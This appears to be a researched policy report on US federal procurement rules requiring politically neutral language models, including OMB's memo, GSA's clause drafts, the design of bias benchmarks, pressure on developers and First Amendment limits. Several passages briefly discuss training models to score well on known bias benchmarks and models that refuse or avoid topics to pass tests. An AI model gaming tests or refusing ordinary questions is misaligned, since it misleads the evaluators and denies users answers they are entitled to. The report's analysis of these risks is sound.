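The memo applies to any language model that an agency procures, whatever the intended use. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the requirements to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. Agencies do not have to apply the memo to models they obtain under free open-source licences, but they should check those models against the principles before using them.

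Whenever an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, in which a developer typically summarises training, known risks and benchmark scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

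A vendor could supply all four without ever having tested its model for political bias.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for further documents, and OMB suggests that agencies may need them for models that serve the public. The vendor might have to describe training that affects factual accuracy, the outputs that its safety filters block, and the system prompts that guide the model when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. The agency can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States and whether the vendor modified the model to comply with another government's rules.

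This second tier includes the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method that Anthropic uses, but the memo does not specify the topics, the judge or the scoring rule. If one vendor reported that its model passed 94% of pairs and another reported a bias score of 0.10 on a scale like OpenAI's, an official could not tell from the two numbers which model was more neutral.

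These documents can influence a purchase even if no model fails. OMB allows agencies to use them to compare offers if the invitation to vendors includes relevant criteria. An agency could then prefer the vendor with the better bias score without deciding what score is good enough. Hickok's objection to letting vendors evaluate themselves is especially strong here, because a vendor that grades itself leniently would gain an advantage over stricter ones.

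OMB also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. These reports cover ordinary use, which questionnaires and prepared prompts cannot. But they are a poor measure of how often a model is biased, because people are more likely to report a slant against their own side and because the number of reports will grow with use. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but an agency whose staff received a million answers could still get almost 100 that do. The memo does not specify how many confirmed violations amount to noncompliance.

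OMB advises agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. Its stated purpose is to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct an identified problem, so a vendor that corrects the problem should be able to keep the contract. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement about a material requirement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss.

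That risk makes vague requirements a bigger problem for vendors. A vendor can truthfully state that it supplied a model card, but it cannot be sure that calling its model neutral is truthful, because OMB has not set a standard for neutrality. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

### GSA's first draft

OMB's approach depends on documents from vendors, and GSA's clause adds tests by the government. The first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March and covered many other matters, such as who owns the data that officials type into a model. GSA intended it for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

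The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed both Unbiased AI Principles, and it again named DEI as a dogma. It was stricter than the order in one respect, because its ban on contractors intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments omitted the exception for judgments that a user requests or can readily see. Read literally, the ban could have applied to a tool an agency had commissioned to draft arguments for the agency's own policy.

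The government could have run automated tests "at any time using its own benchmarks" for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. The contractor would have had to supply the tools for these tests. GSA defined "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through it, so two agencies could have tested the same model with different questions and reached opposite verdicts. Contractors would also have had to carry out new OMB directives on AI during the contract, as far as possible, whenever the government asked.

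Under the draft, the government had no duty to disclose its benchmarks, data or methods, and it could choose whether to share results with the contractor to help fix a problem. If it was dissatisfied, it could suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with the problem. A contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit. The parties to an individual order could negotiate changes to several parts of the clause, but not to the part on neutrality and testing.

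A good reason to keep a benchmark secret is that a contractor that knew the government's questions could train its model to score well on them, as Phan and colleagues did with their own measures. The draft also guarded against this by classifying benchmarks as government data, which contractors may not use to train or improve models even when they have access to it.

Secrecy also prevents a contractor from finding mistakes in a test. Abboud and colleagues showed that changing the AI judge can turn a pass into a fail. A contractor told only that its model had failed could not find out whether the choice of judge had determined the result, whether the questions covered immigration but not taxes, or whether the tester had treated the centre of a questionnaire as neutral.

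The right to test is easier to defend than the secrecy. GSA's draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which means with the actual system prompt, filters and reference documents. This improves on the vendor's paperwork, since a reseller may have changed the model after the developer tested it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy GSA's provision for testing the live system, because a demonstration on a separate version would not show how the purchased service behaves. Zava also advises buyers to keep control of the test cases and the method of judging.

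The draft also barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", which could have affected political answers. Some developers train models to decline to give political opinions of their own, one of the neutral points described earlier. If that counted as a discretionary policy, a contractor might have had to remove a safeguard against bias to comply with a clause that required neutrality.

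GSA (2026) said in its notice of the planned changes that it would consider comments on the draft but not formally respond to them. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), four civil liberties and democracy groups, commented jointly on 3 April. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, industry had criticised the draft mainly for its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's informal way of making rules.

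### The June draft

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the Jenner & Block analysis, found that GSA had relaxed many terms but tightened those on unbiased AI. The earlier draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the revised draft required them to "ensure" it.

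The difference matters because no current method can guarantee neutrality. Under a "commercial efforts" standard, a contractor could defend itself by showing that it had tested its model, corrected the worst problems and followed normal industry practice. A duty to ensure neutrality would put the contractor in breach if the model was politically biased, whatever it had done to prevent this. Even OpenAI's reference answers fell short of a perfect score, so a strict official could probably find some bias in any model.

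Pullin and colleagues also note that the June draft no longer named DEI and instead prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general. It listed ways a contractor might introduce such content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves when it answers. The list made the ban harder to evade, but it also covered decisions that developers make for other reasons, such as leaving low-quality websites out of the training data.

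Many contractors do not make those decisions. A company that resells a model or builds it into a larger product may know little about its training. BSA, a software industry group, said the principles were infeasible to implement and urged GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models. It said companies that only provide a model as a service probably could not comply unless they had built a custom system for the government.

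GSA did give contractors more protection against adverse actions. The government could still run unannounced tests and keep its benchmarks secret beforehand, but it had to reveal them if it cited biased AI as the basis for an adverse action. The contractor could then have checked the questions and scoring. Benchmarks that led to no such action could stay secret, which kept some protection against developers training models specifically to pass them.

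The revised draft also limited the financial risk. The contracting officer, the government official who manages the contract, had to cap termination costs in advance as a percentage of the contract's value. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. GSA also removed the ban on refusals under discretionary policies.

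Reactions depended on the part of the draft being discussed. In *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), the Professional Services Council, a trade association, said that "GSA listened, and it shows", but the improvements it praised concerned licensing, intellectual property and foreign ownership, not neutrality. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies had major objections to the draft, and that the unbiased AI principles were among the disputed terms. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

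### The clause in force since October

GSA issued the current version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation" from GSA's normal regulations, so it applies before formal rulemaking is complete and remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

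Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users seek facts or analysis. The model must still acknowledge uncertainty. This is close to the truth-seeking principle but imposes a weaker duty. Will reports that the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments is gone and that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared.

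The government's powers changed less. It still "reserves the right" to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Both earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the contractor had addressed performance issues. The October clause allows suspension "at any time", without mentioning a fault or a way to end the suspension.

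| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force since 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on ideological judgments | Yes, with DEI named as a dogma | Yes, without naming DEI | Removed |
| Government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Government may run its own bias tests | Yes |
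| Suspension | Until the contractor addresses performance issues | Until the contractor addresses performance issues | At any time |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage of the contract's value, set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The cap substantially protects contractors. If an agency terminated a $2 million order for cause, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs, whereas the March draft set no maximum.

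Accounts of the October clause are less clear about secrecy. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a duty to disclose benchmarks or a right to withhold them, so it is unclear from their accounts whether contractors kept the protection they would have had under the June draft. Disclosure matters a great deal to a contractor that wants to contest a result, especially now that the clause no longer defines neutrality. Zava does report that contractors must make "best efforts" to provide tools for automated testing of the live system.

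The remaining text is hard to reconcile. The clause does not expressly require contractors to avoid ideological content, but the government may test for it and stop using the model. Will (2026) also points out in *‘Hallelujah’*, a report on reactions to the clause, that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA has deleted the list of those principles.

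The word "unsolicited" may narrow the tests somewhat. It resembles the executive order's exception for judgments that a user's prompt calls for, and it suggests that the government should not penalise a model for writing a partisan speech at an official's request. Ordinary policy questions are harder to classify. If someone asks how to reduce shootings and the model recommends stricter gun laws, the user has solicited a recommendation but not necessarily a liberal one, so a tester could count the answer as solicited or unsolicited.

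The broad power to suspend at any time may add less than it seems to, because American agencies can already end most contracts for their own convenience. Suspension is quicker, however, and because it does not require the agency to find that the contractor broke the contract, the agency may never have to defend the test that led to its decision.

The clause also requires a contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increases bias in a model's answers or makes them less truthful. Zava observes that the deadline runs from identification, so the notice may come after the change has taken effect. A contractor that never tests for political bias may also never identify such a change. Before withdrawing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to its replacement for at least 30 days for a major version, or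 15 days for a minor one.

The government's benchmarks will also need maintenance. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Anthropic used that model as the judge in its even-handedness test. An agency that had adopted the test and based its pass mark on that judge's scores would have had to choose a new judge and check whether the pass mark still made sense.

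### Reactions and remaining obligations

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". Tillipman thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, but cautioned that GSA was limited in what it could do while the executive order remained in force.

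Civil liberties groups were also relieved but had reservations. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), supported testing models for bias but objected to the vagueness of "ideological content", which "could mean very different things to different people". McSherry feared that officials could use the phrase to exclude a vendor by deciding that particular content was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thought an administration with a political agenda could still pressure a vendor by interpreting the accuracy requirement broadly, but considered the shorter clause less open to "political weaponization" than the earlier drafts.

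GSA told its critics that it had been "highly collaborative" and had used their comments to clarify definitions, reduce duplicate obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. The changes between drafts give this claim considerable support. GSA dropped the duty to ensure neutrality within about two months of the August deadline for comments, and it set a fixed limit on costs. It would have had little reason to do either if it had simply wanted as much leverage as possible over vendors' politics. However, it kept the right to test for unsolicited ideological content without defining the term, which was the part that most worried McSherry.

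The October text no longer singles out any ideology, so any political slant in how it is applied would have to come from the benchmarks or the officials who use them. The clause would allow a benchmark with equal numbers of liberal and conservative prompts and the same limit on leaning either way. It would also allow a benchmark consisting only of questions about race and gender, which could fail models for left-wing answers while missing right-wing answers on other subjects.

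Vendors have obligations beyond GSA's softer wording. OMB still requires agencies to include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in new contracts for language models, and the order still names DEI. On 20 October, one day after the GSA clause took effect, the Defense Department's head of contracting policy issued the memo calling compliance with the order mandatory. A company that sells the same model to several agencies may therefore have to satisfy different wording in each contract. GSA planned to add its clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November and has promised another round of public comment during the formal rulemaking. It had set no dates for that rulemaking when it issued the clause.

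## How control of a test can become pressure on developers

The October clause lets the government choose its own benchmark and stop using a model at any time. For that power to change a model's politics, the tester must have enough freedom over the test to decide whether a model passes, and failing must be worse for the developer than changing the model. The developer must then work out what the tester wants and adjust the model accordingly. The change affects the public only if they also use the adjusted model.

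### One set of answers, two verdicts

A simple pass rule shows how much freedom a tester has. Suppose the tester scores each of a model's answers from -2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). Let xᵢ be the score on question i and wᵢ the weight that the tester gives the question. The overall score is the weighted average

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the model passes if

|S − n| ≤ d

where n is the neutral point and d is the greatest distance from it that the tester accepts. The developer controls only the answers, while the tester chooses the questions, the weights, n and d.

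The table shows invented scores for one model on ten issues. One tester picks six social and policing issues because critics of AI complain about those most (selection A). Another picks six issues that involve public spending or regulation because officials will write about those most (selection B). Both have a reasonable argument for their choice.

| Issue | Model's score | Selection A | Selection B |
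|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | -2 | Yes | No |
| Affirmative action | -2 | Yes | No |
| Transgender athletes | -1 | Yes | No |
| Gun control | -1 | Yes | No |
| Immigration enforcement | -1 | Yes | Yes |
| Police funding | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum wage | -1 | No | Yes |
| School vouchers | +1 | No | Yes |
| Rent control | +1 | No | Yes |
| Nuclear power | +1 | No | Yes |
| **Average** | **-0.40** | **-1.00** | **+0.33** |

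With equal weights, a neutral point of 0 and a limit of 0.5, the model fails on selection A for leaning left and passes on selection B. It also passes on all ten issues together, with a score of -0.40, but the tester could make it fail without dropping a question. Doubling the weight of the first four issues moves the score to -0.71. Moving the neutral point to +0.2, perhaps because the midpoint between the parties lies there, puts the model 0.6 away from it. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would also make the model fail.

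The model's answers still limit what results a tester can produce. With equal weights, the model passes on 149 of the 210 possible choices of six issues from these ten, and fails on the other 61, always for leaning left. A model that took the left-wing side on all ten issues would fail whichever six the tester picked. Control of the questions therefore matters most for models with mixed or moderate answers, which most current models seem to have.

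### Guessing what the tester wants

Failure can cost a developer a contract, and the GSA clause adds suspension and, after termination for cause, decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order. A developer has a financial reason to change its model in advance if

(reduction in the chance of failing) × (loss from failing) > cost of the change

Roose reports in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025. Suppose a developer expected to make $50 million from such a contract, and changing its model would cut the chance of losing it from 10% to 5%. The change would be worth up to $2.5 million, and rewriting a system prompt costs far less than that. The developer could make the change before any official had run a test.

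Some orders are too small for the formal penalties to matter. According to IT Brew's *Woke AI not yet part of private–public partnerships* (2025), Google offered its Gemini chatbot to federal agencies for $0.47 each, and 25% of that is about 12 cents. Google confirmed that the price referred to Trump being the 47th president. A company selling at this price presumably cares more about future sales and the administration's goodwill than about the order, and a public finding of bias could damage both.

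Under GSA's March draft, the government could test models without disclosing its methods, as Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) notes. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the draft also gave no standard for distinguishing "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Without the questions or a standard, a developer preparing for the test would have to rely on what officials have said they dislike.

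David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the executive order, told reporters that among ideological biases "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Sacks also credited Christopher Rufo, a strategist who has campaigned against DEI programmes at colleges, with helping to define "woke" for the order, according to an Associated Press report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). These remarks are not contract terms, but a sensible vendor would still prepare for questions about race and gender before questions about rent control.

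In the example, the developer could make the answers on affirmative action and transgender athletes neutral and leave the other eight unchanged. The score on selection A would rise from -1.0 to -0.5, just enough to pass, and the score on selection B would not change. The developer would have followed the tester's known preferences without knowing which selection the tester would use.

Alternatively, the developer could try to make the model pass whatever questions and weights the tester chooses, which requires keeping every answer within d of the neutral point. Balanced answers would achieve this, and a government that wants neutrality could fairly count that as success. Refusing to answer would be an easier way to achieve it if the tester scores refusals as zero. A tester can discourage refusals by penalising them, as OpenAI's rubric does, but a developer that cannot see the scoring rule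 does not know whether it includes that penalty.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggests that developers might comply by adding filters that stop chatbots from answering prompts about subjects such as DEI or climate change. Such filters already exist for other purposes and can be crude. For example, ChatGPT refused prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but answered when a user added his middle initial.

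Avoiding a subject can make a model's answers worse. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps to assess a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress and how readily adults consider a diagnosis of autism or ADHD, so a model that ignores gender may repeat a common error. The paper argues that developers face immediate penalties for mishandling identity, while the harm from ignoring it is diffuse and harder to see.

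Their evidence also shows that this caution predates the executive order. When they interviewed chatbots in November 2024, Claude 3 Opus at first declined to consider people's social groups and insisted on treating everyone as an individual. The researchers attribute such defaults partly to earlier efforts to prevent stereotyping, a concern more common on the left. If a model avoids race or gender today, the cause could be pressure from either side.

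### From the government's version to the public's

Whether a change reaches the public depends on how the developer makes it. A developer with a separate government version could use a new system prompt or filter to change its political answers for officials without changing them for everyone else. Brent Mitchell of Google Public Sector told IT Brew that Gemini for Government, for example, is a dedicated version in a cloud environment that customers control.

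Changes made in training are harder to confine to one customer. If the developer retrains a model that serves all its customers, everyone gets the new answers. If it retrains a separate copy, it has to test and update two models for as long as the contract lasts. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that vendors might respond to the March draft with costly "government-only" versions. The law firm was writing about licence terms rather than political bias, but separate versions would add costs in either case.

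An easy fix to the system prompt therefore makes spillover less likely, while a rule that covers training makes it more likely. The October clause covers training as well as configuration, since it asks for reasonable efforts in how contractors "design, train, and configure" a model, as Will reports.

### One question as proof of bias

A separate government version would not protect a developer from officials who judge its public chatbot. In July 2025, two weeks before the executive order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The letters concerned a single prompt, in which a nonprofit had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism.

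In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) stated that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had placed Trump last and that another had refused to answer. He called the results "openly biased" and cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, his Jewish relatives and his support for Israel. He suggested that Microsoft might have violated Missouri's consumer protection law by misleading consumers about its product. His office requested information, including all documents on the training data and design that had led to the unfavourable ranking, and asked for "voluntary compliance" within 30 days.

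This test of political bias has obvious faults. It consists of one question, and the letter mentions no repeated runs or comparison question about another politician. A ranking also has to put someone last. If five chatbots each ranked the presidents at random, three or more would put Trump last about 6% of the time. The result therefore hints at a shared tendency, though models trained on similar text do not give independent answers. It cannot show that the tendency is a bias, because people disagree about how to weigh a president's policy on Israel against their conduct at home. Bailey also did not specify which ranking would have been acceptable.

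The Missouri Attorney General's Office was inconsistent about which three chatbots had ranked Trump last. Its press release named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, but its letter to Microsoft included Copilot. Four companies received letters, so at least one had to explain a ranking that its chatbot never gave.

Some of Bailey's questions were reasonable. He asked in his letter whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics, or had reason to believe the algorithms did so. An official with results from a large and balanced set of prompts could fairly ask the same thing. But Bailey also demanded the records behind one unwelcome answer about a president of his own party.

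Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the complaint as the logical opposite of one that House Republicans were pursuing at the time. House Republicans suspected developers of censoring their models too much, while Bailey in effect wanted more control over what the models wrote about Trump. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* argues that the letters raise doubts about what officials would mean in practice by the "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality" that Trump had promised.

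Bailey, a public official, treated a very weak test as proof of bias and used it to make a legal threat. He relied on consumer law, so the case is not evidence of how federal agencies treat their contractors.

### What developers did after the order

Developers' first public responses to the executive order gave little sign of change. The Star reports that OpenAI was waiting for more detailed guidance but believed that its work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. Microsoft declined to comment. Musk's company xAI pointed to an earlier statement praising Trump's AI announcements and did not answer a question about how the order would affect Grok.

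Two months later, Google, OpenAI and the software company Box told IT Brew that contract negotiations did not yet involve the order. Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government business, said he was "waiting for the government to tell us how to certify" compliance. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's acquisition service, agreed that negotiating over the order would make no sense before the guidance came out. But he added that the developers "know that these are our expectations going forward". His remark is direct evidence that officials expected developers to prepare for rules that did not yet exist, but it does not show that any developer changed a model as a result.

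OpenAI and Anthropic took the most visible step that autumn, when they published their bias evaluations. Andrew Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that they did so "under pressure from policymakers and the public". The timing supports this, but both companies had begun the underlying work before the order. Anthropic had trained Claude towards even-handedness since early 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the order, so the order can hardly have shaped most of that model's training or caused much of its improvement over older models.

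Political pressure had also started before the order. Roose reports that House Republicans subpoenaed leading AI developers in March 2025 to find out whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. In the same month, according to IT Brew, TechCrunch reported that Google had removed mentions of diversity and equity from its web page on responsible AI. Google may have been responding to the new administration, but it could not have been responding to the order, which Trump had not yet signed. The edit also does not necessarily mean that Google changed a model.

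Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce slant. Hall's participants preferred unslanted answers whatever their party, so a company could move its model towards the centre to please its users. Moving it past the centre to suit an administration would make the product worse for most customers. A shift to the right of neutral would therefore be better evidence of government pressure than a shift towards neutral.

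Dunivin and colleagues make the broadest claim about the order's effect. They argue that because people can always dispute what counts as political bias or truthfulness, the order turns federal contracting into "an instrument for disciplining AI developers" whose models treat social identity in a progressive way. They also report anecdotally that GPT-5 seemed to differ from the older models they had interviewed in its political forthrightness, and Claude 4 in its expressions of compassion.

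Contracts could discipline developers in this way, but the anecdote is weak evidence that they have. The researchers did not repeat their interviews on the newer models, and Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models in May 2025, two months before the order. Their proposal also gives the order's defenders some support. They want developers to choose an explicit moral position on identity and build models around it, and they accept that such a design cannot be pluralist "in any strong sense". A buyer who does not share that position has an obvious reason to object. But they also want the position to be open to inspection, so a developer who followed their advice might qualify for the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see.

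Pressure has also come from Democrats. On the day the order was signed, Senator Markey published a letter urging Anthropic to fight it (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Markey could not cancel a contract, but a developer that visibly changed its model to please Republicans would have risked conflict with Democrats.

Companies have also been willing to object in public. Will reports that Palantir told GSA it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that companies that only operate a model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality. Some companies warned that they might seek government work outside GSA. Vendors who feared retaliation for any disagreement would probably have been quieter. GSA later removed much of the language the companies disliked.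 Agencies want good models, which gives the companies that make them some leverage.

No agency appears to have refused, suspended or ended a contract because of a finding of political bias. News coverage of the rules and the arguments about them up to early December 2026 includes no such case. The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about the uses the company allows, not the result of a bias test. The absence of cases proves little so far, because the GSA clause has been in force for less than seven weeks and an agency that quietly prefers another vendor may never publish its reasons. If developers adjust their models in advance, there would also be few failures to report.

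### The case for testing what the government buys

Defenders of the rules argue that the government, like any buyer, has the right to specify the product it buys. An agency that serves people of every political view has good reason to want a model that does not favour one party, just as it would want its employees to keep campaigning out of official letters. The executive order describes this as an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". A developer that dislikes the specification can decline to sell to the government and keep its private customers.

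Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, calls the order "pretty light touch". He told the Associated Press, as The Star reports, that the order does not require or forbid particular outputs and does not prohibit an ideological agenda, as long as the developer discloses any deliberate steering. This is a fair reading of the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. His description fits the GSA clause less well, because a government test for "unsolicited ideological content" applies to a model's answers regardless of what the developer has disclosed.

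A buyer can also use the measurements to complain about a real fault. Most models lean left by default when measured by questionnaires, comparisons with legislators' language or ratings by the public, and developers had not removed this lean by the time the order appeared. Officials who worked on the order told Roose that pressure through procurement was necessary to stop developers from skewing their models' answers.

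It is less clear whether any bias is deliberate. The investor and Trump adviser Marc Andreessen called Gemini's racially diverse pictures of the Founding Fathers "100% intentional". Google said it had overcompensated for the tendency of image tools to favour lighter-skinned people. Even Musk, who has tried for years to build an "anti-woke" chatbot, has complained that liberal bias is hard to remove because there is so much "woke content" online. An agency does not need to settle this question, because an unintended fault can still be a good reason not to buy a product.

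The best argument for a government test may be that somebody chooses a model's politics with or without one. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that until better tools exist, "tech executives are effectively left to decide" the ideological direction of their models. Voters did not elect these executives and cannot easily see what they have chosen. Hall also objects to companies that grade themselves, comparing them to students who mark their own exams. A government test would at least involve a second party with different interests.

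But the government has political interests too. Hall does not want governments or a few chief executives to impose their worldviews, and would base a model's defaults on the judgements of ordinary Americans. McSherry of the EFF told Will that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand the requirements. Being the buyer justifies the government in testing models and rejecting those that fail, but not in choosing test questions to suit its own side.

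### Which steps have evidence behind them

It is well established that a tester's choices can affect the result for a model with moderate leanings. The ten-item example is invented, but the same thing happens in real tests. In the LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5's apparent lean shrank sharply when the instructions and questions changed, and a tester could have defended either version of the test.

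The rules include penalties, but no agency is known to have applied one over political bias. It is plausible that developers change their models in advance, but this has not been shown. Gruenbaum's remark shows that officials expected preparation, and some is likely because a system prompt takes little effort to write. No study has yet compared the same developer's models before and after the order in a way that separates its effect from ordinary product improvement. There are also no measurements supporting the fear that models will hedge and refuse more, or showing that changes made for government contracts carry over to public versions.

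The pressure seems to be directed at left-leaning answers. Sacks and the order singled out DEI, and Bailey objected to criticism of a Republican president. But there is no evidence that a federal tester has failed a left-leaning model while passing one that leaned equally far right.

Most models still leaned left by default in tests from 2026, so developers did not simply give the administration what it wanted. Grok may have moved towards the centre after the summer of 2025, but the two studies that suggest this used different questions and methods, and Musk had wanted a less liberal Grok long before the order.

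If a model's answers on race and gender, which officials have criticised, moved to the right while its answers on subjects such as the minimum wage stayed the same, the change would be hard to explain without government influence. User demand for neutrality would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could look for this pattern by asking the same questions of archived and current versions of a model, and of its government and public versions.

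## Legal limits on ideological conditions in government contracts

American law gives the government wide freedom to choose what it buys and what it says, but less freedom to use a contract to control what a supplier says elsewhere. Although nobody has a right to a federal contract, the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions* bars the government from withholding one to restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Whether a neutrality requirement is lawful therefore depends on which version of a model it covers and why officials enforce it.

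### What the government may attach to its money

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the government's best precedent. Federal regulations barred clinics from using federally funded family planning projects to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations by five votes to four, reasoning that the government could fund one activity without funding another, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes that used other money. In later cases, the Court described *Rust* as a case in which the government used private speakers to deliver its own message.

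In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition by six votes to two. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some wanted to stay neutral because they worked with sex workers. The Court reasoned that Congress could specify what its money paid for but could not control a group's speech outside the funded program. The requirement did this because a group cannot profess one belief while spending federal money and another the rest of the time. Chief Justice Roberts conceded that the line between these two kinds of condition is not always clear.

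The government can also violate the First Amendment by ending a contract because of the contractor's speech. Keen Umbehr, who collected rubbish for a Kansas county, criticised its commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers, and they ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment gives contractors protection similar to that of public employees. A contractor must show that speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interest in running its services well outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court left open whether companies bidding for a first contract have the same protection.

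### Pressure outside a contract

Two cases from 2024 limit what officials can do to companies that are not their suppliers. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not threaten companies to make them suppress its speech.

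*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Both states accused the platforms of bias against conservatives. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing and ordering posts for a feed is expressive activity, and that a state may not interfere with it merely to achieve a better ideological balance.

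If that reasoning applies to chatbots, a law requiring every chatbot in the country to be politically balanced would face a serious constitutional objection to the government's purpose, even if its test for balance were perfectly fair.

### Whether a model's output is its developer's speech

Courts have not settled whether the reasoning covers chatbots. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use language models to create, but does not give models speech rights of their own. They think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Courts have often asked how much software communicates ideas and how much it merely performs a function, and a model does both.

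The best argument for treating a model's answers as the developer's speech is that developers make editorial choices in training, which resemble a platform's rules for its feed. But no employee chooses the words of a particular answer, which also depend on the user's prompt. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody* about a platform that lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case, but allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights.

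A developer that defends a left-leaning answer as speech expressing its own editorial judgement could also come closer to admitting the intentional encoding that Executive Order 14319 restricts. If it attributes the lean to its raters instead, it avoids that admission but has a weaker claim to be the speaker.

### The government's version and the public's

The table applies the precedents to five invented situations. The results are predictions, and those for public chatbots assume that courts treat the output as protected speech.

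| Government action | Closest precedent | Probable result under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| An agency requires its own chatbot to present both sides of policy disputes | *Rust* | Lawful |
| An agency requires its own chatbot to defend the administration's policies | *Rust* | Probably lawful |
| An agency buys only from developers whose public chatbots pass its bias test | *Alliance for Open Society* and *Moody* | Probably unlawful |
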